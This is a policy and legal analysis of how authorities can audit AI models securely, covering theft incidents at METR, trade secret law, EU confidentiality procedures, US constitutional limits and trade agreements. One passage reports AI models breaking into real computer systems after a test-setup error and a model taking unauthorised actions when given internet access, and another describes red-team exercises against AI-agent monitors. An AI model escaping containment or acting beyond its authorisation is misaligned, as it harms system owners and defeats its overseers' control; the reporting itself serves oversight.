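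In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a rented server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login page, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the AI company had given METR for free.

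METR took so long to notice the theft partly because it was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages. Its dashboard also didn't show everyone the requests that the AI company had rejected for exceeding its limits, and METR had no way to cap spending on the key. Better logs might have exposed the theft within days, which supports the providers' view that good logs matter.

The second incident came closer to something valuable. In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished data open to queries through its public website. The data should have come only from public models, but it included some sensitive output from non-public ones. The attackers tried the address for these queries in passing but apparently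 didn't find the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR paid them a reward.

METR sorts its data into four categories:

1. Material it has already published.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and the keys to those models.
3. Output from private models or hidden reasoning traces, and the keys to unreleased models or versions without safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as details of a model's design and training, release dates or internal incidents.

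The March thief had a key from the second category. A key from the third would have been much worse, because the thief could have used a model with no safeguards, but only until someone cancelled the key. METR's list doesn't mention weights, and METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API under a non-disclosure agreement, so a break-in at METR would not have let a thief copy that model. If METR had kept copies of its clients' weights, one carelessly built app could have led to permanent damage.

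Since then METR has hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. A small university team could not easily do the same and would be better off working on the provider's computers.

Providers have had similar problems with their own contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic closed it within hours of an outside tip in April 2026. A company that already gives many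 contractors access to its models can hardly argue that a few vetted auditors are an unacceptable risk, though it can fairly insist that they meet a higher standard than the contractors did.

The model under test can also cause a breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its models' break-ins to real computer systems, which the company reported in July, began with a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment. The models were meant to have no internet access. In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately let Claude Mythos 5 use the internet during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In both cases the safeguards against hacking were off, as they often have to be in such tests. An auditor running such tests needs to contain the models as securely as it protects them from theft.

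Outsiders can also improve security. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A Redwood Research employee took part in the OpenAI exercise. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. The monitoring systems mainly watch for misbehaving AI agents, so the findings may do little to stop foreign spies, but the systems should also catch an agent that helps to steal weights.

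#### The Commission's experts

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must "take into account and assess" whether the expert has, or has access to, information security protocols. The expert must promise to keep sensitive information confidential and to maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the expert fails to maintain adequate confidentiality measures.

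CCIA Europe asked for a strict security requirement that the European Commission would verify, and for experts to delete what they hold when their contracts end. The Commission included neither a minimum security standard nor a duty to delete in its article on experts. Both would be easy to add to each expert's contract, and they would remove one of the industry's better objections.

Under the wording "has access to", an expert without a secure laboratory can use someone else's. The Commission could run a single well-protected site for all its experts, or have them work at the provider's. Either would be easier to secure than a dozen university departments with separate access controls.

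### Models that anyone can download

Some providers publish their models' weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China has embraced these open-weight models, and that researchers think this is helping it catch up with the United States.

Theft isn't a concern once the provider has published the model's weights. An authority can download the model, fine-tune it, read its activations and search for failures with gradients, all on its own computers. It doesn't need permission, a secure room or an agreement about logs, and the provider won't see the test. Several of the experiments on hidden behaviours and lie detection used Llama 3.3 70B for this reason. Theft is still a risk before release, when the provider may not have decided whether to publish the weights.

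Hosting is more complicated because, as BSA notes, an open-weight model may be running in thousands of places across the EU. The companies that run it may have fine-tuned it or removed its safeguards, so examining the published file won't show how each version behaves. BSA sensibly suggests that the Commission approach these hosts directly when it needs their computers.

An authority with the weights may still not know how they were produced, because the published file doesn't include development records such as the training data and early checkpoints. The auditing games showed that training data can lead an investigator to the cause of a fault much faster than the weights alone. The Commission would have to request these records from the provider, as it would for a closed model, but a provider that refused could no longer cite the risk of the weights being stolen.

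## Trade secrets and the legal limits on compelled disclosure

A provider that has published its model's weights can still refuse to hand over the training records by arguing that they are trade secrets. Providers can make the same claim about nearly everything inside a closed model, often correctly. But an authority may be entitled to see a fact even if it is a trade secret.

### What counts as a trade secret

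*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily available to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

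The weights of a closed model easily qualify as trade secrets. A rival who had them could avoid the cost of training, and providers guard them more closely than almost anything else. The law requires only reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a provider doesn't lose protection just because a foreign intelligence service could break in.

It is less clear whether a model's architecture can be a trade secret. Most leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, so nobody can claim that design as a secret. But the directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components, which could cover the number and arrangement of a model's layers. If press reports make it generally known that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, OpenAI can no longer claim that fact as a secret, though it can still claim the details. The directive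 also allows a rival to discover the same design independently or, unless a contract forbids it, to work it out by studying a product it lawfully has.

Training methods usually qualify as trade secrets, because rivals would like to copy the combination of data order, rewards and settings. The skills and experience that employees gain in their normal work do not qualify, so a researcher who changes jobs can use their sense of what works at the new job but cannot take the file of settings.

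Reasoning traces that any customer can read aren't trade secrets. A large collection of hidden traces has commercial value because rivals could train on it, but a single hidden trace about a riddle is probably trivial, and the directive excludes trivial information. An auditor who wants the traces from one incident may therefore be asking for little that trade secret law protects.

Bad test results are the most awkward case. Information can have commercial value under the directive's recitals if disclosing it would harm a company's business interests, so a provider might claim that a failed safety test is a trade secret because customers would leave if they heard about it. But the recitals also require a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a court might well decide that hiding a danger from customers is not one. The directive also protects people who reveal misconduct in the public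 interest.

### Why telling an authority need not end the secret

Information stops being secret when people in the field generally know it or can easily get it. Showing it to an official who must keep it confidential doesn't end its secrecy.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive also makes it lawful to acquire or disclose a trade secret whenever EU or national law requires or allows it. The directive does not affect rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest, so a provider can't use it to refuse a request for access under the AI Act. The recitals mention audits required by law as another example, so the same exception could cover AI audits if a future law made them compulsory.

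However, the directive also does not affect the rules that let authorities publish information they hold. Providers' protection against publication comes mainly from Article 78 of the AI Act and the EU treaties. The treaties forbid EU officials from disclosing business secrets, even after they leave their jobs, and the implementing regulation applies the same duty to outside experts.

Confidentiality duties preserve a trade secret's legal status, but an expert can still carry know-how from one company to the next without breaking a promise. This problem is smaller when fewer people see the most valuable details.

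### How the Commission handles claims of secrecy

Suppose the Commission is preparing to fine one provider and has collected documents from a rival for comparison. When the first provider asks to see the file, the rival has more to fear, because the file could reveal its secrets to a competitor.

The European Commission can require the rival to mark what it considers secret and justify the claim for each document or part of a document. The rival may also have to supply a redacted version with a short description of each deletion. If it doesn't do this in time, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. This discourages companies from marking every page confidential.

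The provider facing the fine can name outside lawyers and experts, but not its own employees, to read the unredacted file. They can use what they read only in that case or related ones, and the Commission can make them read some or all of the file at its premises. If one of them goes to work for the provider or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm they no longer have access to the documents.

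If these readers find something their client needs to know, they have one week from getting access to ask for a redacted version the client can see, or for permission to show the document to more outsiders. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, where the wider access is essential to the defence.

The Commission may also disagree that something is secret, or decide that the need to disclose it outweighs the need to protect it. It then tells the company that supplied the document, and the company has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still order disclosure in a decision that gives its reasons, but it must wait at least another week before releasing anything. The company can use that time to ask the EU's General Court to stop the release.

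#### Whether the safeguards are too weak

CCIA Europe said the draft gave overly broad access to the file. It warned that source code and other very sensitive secrets could reach third parties, and wanted access limited to those who need to know. It also said that the Commission has too much discretion over redactions, and that one week is too short to object when many documents are in dispute.

The complaint about broad access is overstated. Rivals' own staff see only redacted versions, and a company that faces a heavy fine must be able to check the evidence. Intel could not have challenged the Commission's figure for Dell without seeing the evidence behind it.

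CCIA Europe has a better point about source code, because the rules on the file treat a program worth billions much like an ordinary email. The Commission could largely avoid the problem by putting only the results of its analyses in the file and leaving the weights and code on the provider's computers. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold documents that are more sensitive.

The criticism of the one-week deadline is also fair. A company with 300 disputed passages would have to defend about 43 a day. The final regulation allows extensions of time limits "set by the Commission", but the regulation itself sets this one, so a company can't be sure of getting more time. The Commission could solve this by sending its notices in batches.

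CCIA Europe also worries that an expert who evaluates several competing providers may unintentionally pass secrets between them. This could happen, but an expert who has seen several companies' models can also tell which safeguards are normal and which are poor. So few people are qualified that banning experts from evaluating competitors would probably do more harm than good.

The detailed rules on secrecy claims cover material that the Commission obtains for proceedings that could end in a fine. An evaluation can take place long before such proceedings, and until they begin, providers depend on the more general duties in Article 78. Neither CCIA Europe nor the final text deals with this smaller gap.

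### Who decides whether a secret outweighs a right to know

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar conflict in February 2025 (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She asked how the agency had reached that result. It gave her a score suggesting her credit was very good and said further details were a trade secret.

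EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The EU Court of Justice held that this means the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

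The Court also ruled that a company claiming the details are secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with EU law because the interests have to be weighed in each case.

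The judgment undermines the idea that a provider can decide for itself what is too secret for an authority to see. But it concerns personal data and automated decisions, so it gives nobody a right to inspect the weights of a general-purpose model. It also shows that the person affected and the authority may need different facts. A customer turned down by an AI model could learn a lot from hearing that she would have been accepted with a different postcode, but the authority may need the model itself to check that claim.

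### What the American constitution allows

If an American law gave officials a right to examine a model's weights, a provider could argue that the inspection was an unreasonable search, that the government had taken its property, or that the law forced it to speak.

#### Unreasonable search

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people. When an agency demands documents, courts mostly ask whether it has the legal authority to demand them, whether the documents are relevant and whether the demand is reasonably specific. A demand for one model's training records in connection with a known incident should meet this test, but a demand for everything a company has ever written about AI would not.

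Inspections without a warrant are harder to justify. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court noted that it had accepted looser rules for only four closely regulated industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. AI is not on that list, so a law on inspecting models should let providers seek such a review before they can be punished for refusing, which would delay an inspection but not prevent it.

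#### Taking property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides, and the agency could publish the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking. Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose data submitted after 1978 and chose to apply for a licence anyway, so disclosing that data was not a taking. The Court also declined to block disclosure in advance, since Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

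A confidential inspection of a model would still let the provider keep its trade secrets from rivals, so a claim for compensation would probably be weak. A law that made training methods public would be more vulnerable to such a claim. Its defenders would argue that providers who release new models after the law takes effect have accepted its terms, as Monsanto did.

Later cases weaken that argument. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though tobacco companies could have avoided the law by not selling there. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend the Monsanto ruling to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." To rely on Monsanto, a state would have to persuade a court that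 an advanced AI model is more like a dangerous pesticide than an ordinary product such as raisins.

California has so far prevailed in the first AI case on this point. Its AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. As Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* explains, he accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract.

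xAI could still win with better evidence. The law also covers models that companies released before it existed, and their developers can say that nobody warned them. But Jones Walker, a law firm, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, so xAI will have to explain why its own position is different.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the tests that courts use. A law that dictates what someone says normally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. For commercial speech, such as advertising and product information, the state usually has to show only that the law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The most lenient test applies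 to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but judges have been narrowing it. Some have treated scientific disagreement about a risk, such as whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, as enough to make a warning controversial.

Bernal used the middle test for AB 2013 because summaries of training data help customers compare models. He thought it was too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. On 18 November, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse him, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). xAI also sued in April to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

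Nine days before xAI's request, the same appeals court had ruled on two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California may for now require large companies to disclose their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, because these are facts about their operations. The state may not require them to disclose their suppliers' and customers' emissions or to publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change. The court objected that a risk assessment requires predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, in a form the state chooses. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still present their full case.

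AI laws contain both kinds of requirement. Disclosing the size of a dataset or the number of safety incidents resembles disclosing a company's own emissions. A published assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate risk reports, and that similarity could be a problem for California's SB 53. California could reply that SB 53 mostly makes companies publish safety policies they design themselves. Sokhansanj and Arnold mention an earlier decision in which the court suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have.

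Keeping the reports confidential doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law, which made online companies assess the risks their products posed to children. The law required companies to give those assessments to the attorney general on request but kept them from the public. The court still applied strict scrutiny, because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful.

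An authority is therefore less open to legal challenge if it asks for things that already exist, such as weights, logs and test results, and forms its own opinion of them. If it then publishes that opinion, the compelled-speech objection is much weaker because the government is speaking for itself. The search and property rules still apply.

### Source code in trade agreements

Providers may also point to trade agreements that stop governments from demanding source code. Negotiators wrote these clauses mainly to prevent a country from making foreign companies hand over their technology in return for permission to sell there.

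| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Exception for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), 2018 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import or sale | None specifically for investigations, though a government can require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
| United States, Mexico and Canada, as signed for 2020 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import or sale | A regulator or court can require it for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding, with safeguards against leaks |
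| EU and United Kingdom, 2021 | Source code of software | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online, with safeguards against leaks |

The exceptions in the two later agreements would cover many investigations of a dangerous model. The North American wording may not cover routine audits, because a regulator checking every new model before release might not have a "specific" investigation. Under the European wording, a company could dispute, for example, whether a model's help with a biological weapon is a matter of users' safety online.

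None of these clauses mentions weights, and a list of learned numbers is not obviously source code or an algorithm expressed in source code. Trade law might therefore make it easier for a regulator to demand the weights than the training program, although the weights are far more valuable.

In practice, the source-code clauses in trade agreements are a modest obstacle to disclosure. Companies generally can't enforce them and have to persuade their governments to start a dispute. Support for the clauses has also weakened. The United States stopped backing such a rule at the World Trade Organization in 2023, saying it wanted room to regulate technology at home, and the e-commerce text that negotiators produced there in 2024 has no source-code clause.

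### What the public should learn

Most of the legal difficulties above arise when secrets reach rivals or the public. An authority can avoid these difficulties by examining a model in confidence and publishing only its conclusions, but the Commission's regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish any. Uuk wanted published summaries, which the final text leaves out. He also wanted independent researchers and affected companies to be able to submit evidence during proceedings, and compared this with EU competition law, which already lets interested third parties comment.

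The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting transparency in the American case, argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about how AI systems work. People need that information as customers and as citizens. The same reasoning applies to regulators, because voters can't judge whether the AI Office is doing its job if they never learn what it examined.

Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for its documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. It would very likely refuse while a case is open.

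In drug regulation, an authority can publish more than companies would like. The European Medicines Agency releases clinical trial reports after redacting some passages. When PTC Therapeutics tried to keep a whole report confidential, the Court of Justice sided with the agency in 2020 because the company had not shown specifically how releasing individual passages would harm it. xAI's claim failed at the first stage in California for much the same reason.

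Publication can cause harm even if it reveals no trade secret. A description of an unrepaired weakness helps attackers, and news of a preliminary concern can hurt a company later found to have done nothing wrong. The Commission could deal with both problems by waiting to publish until the provider has replied and had a fixed period to repair the weakness. It should be able to warn the public sooner if people are already in danger.

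A useful summary would name the model and version, the question the examiners asked, the access they had and anything the provider refused. It would also give the conclusion, how confident the examiners were and what the provider now has to do. It would leave out weights, training details and prompts that defeat the safeguards. The Commission can already make companies describe each passage they redact from a file, and those descriptions could go into the public version. SB 53 similarly lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the company has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

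The Commission should also publish a summary when it finds nothing wrong. Otherwise a provider could advertise that its model had passed an EU evaluation, and customers could not tell whether the examiners had spent a month with the weights or three days with an API.
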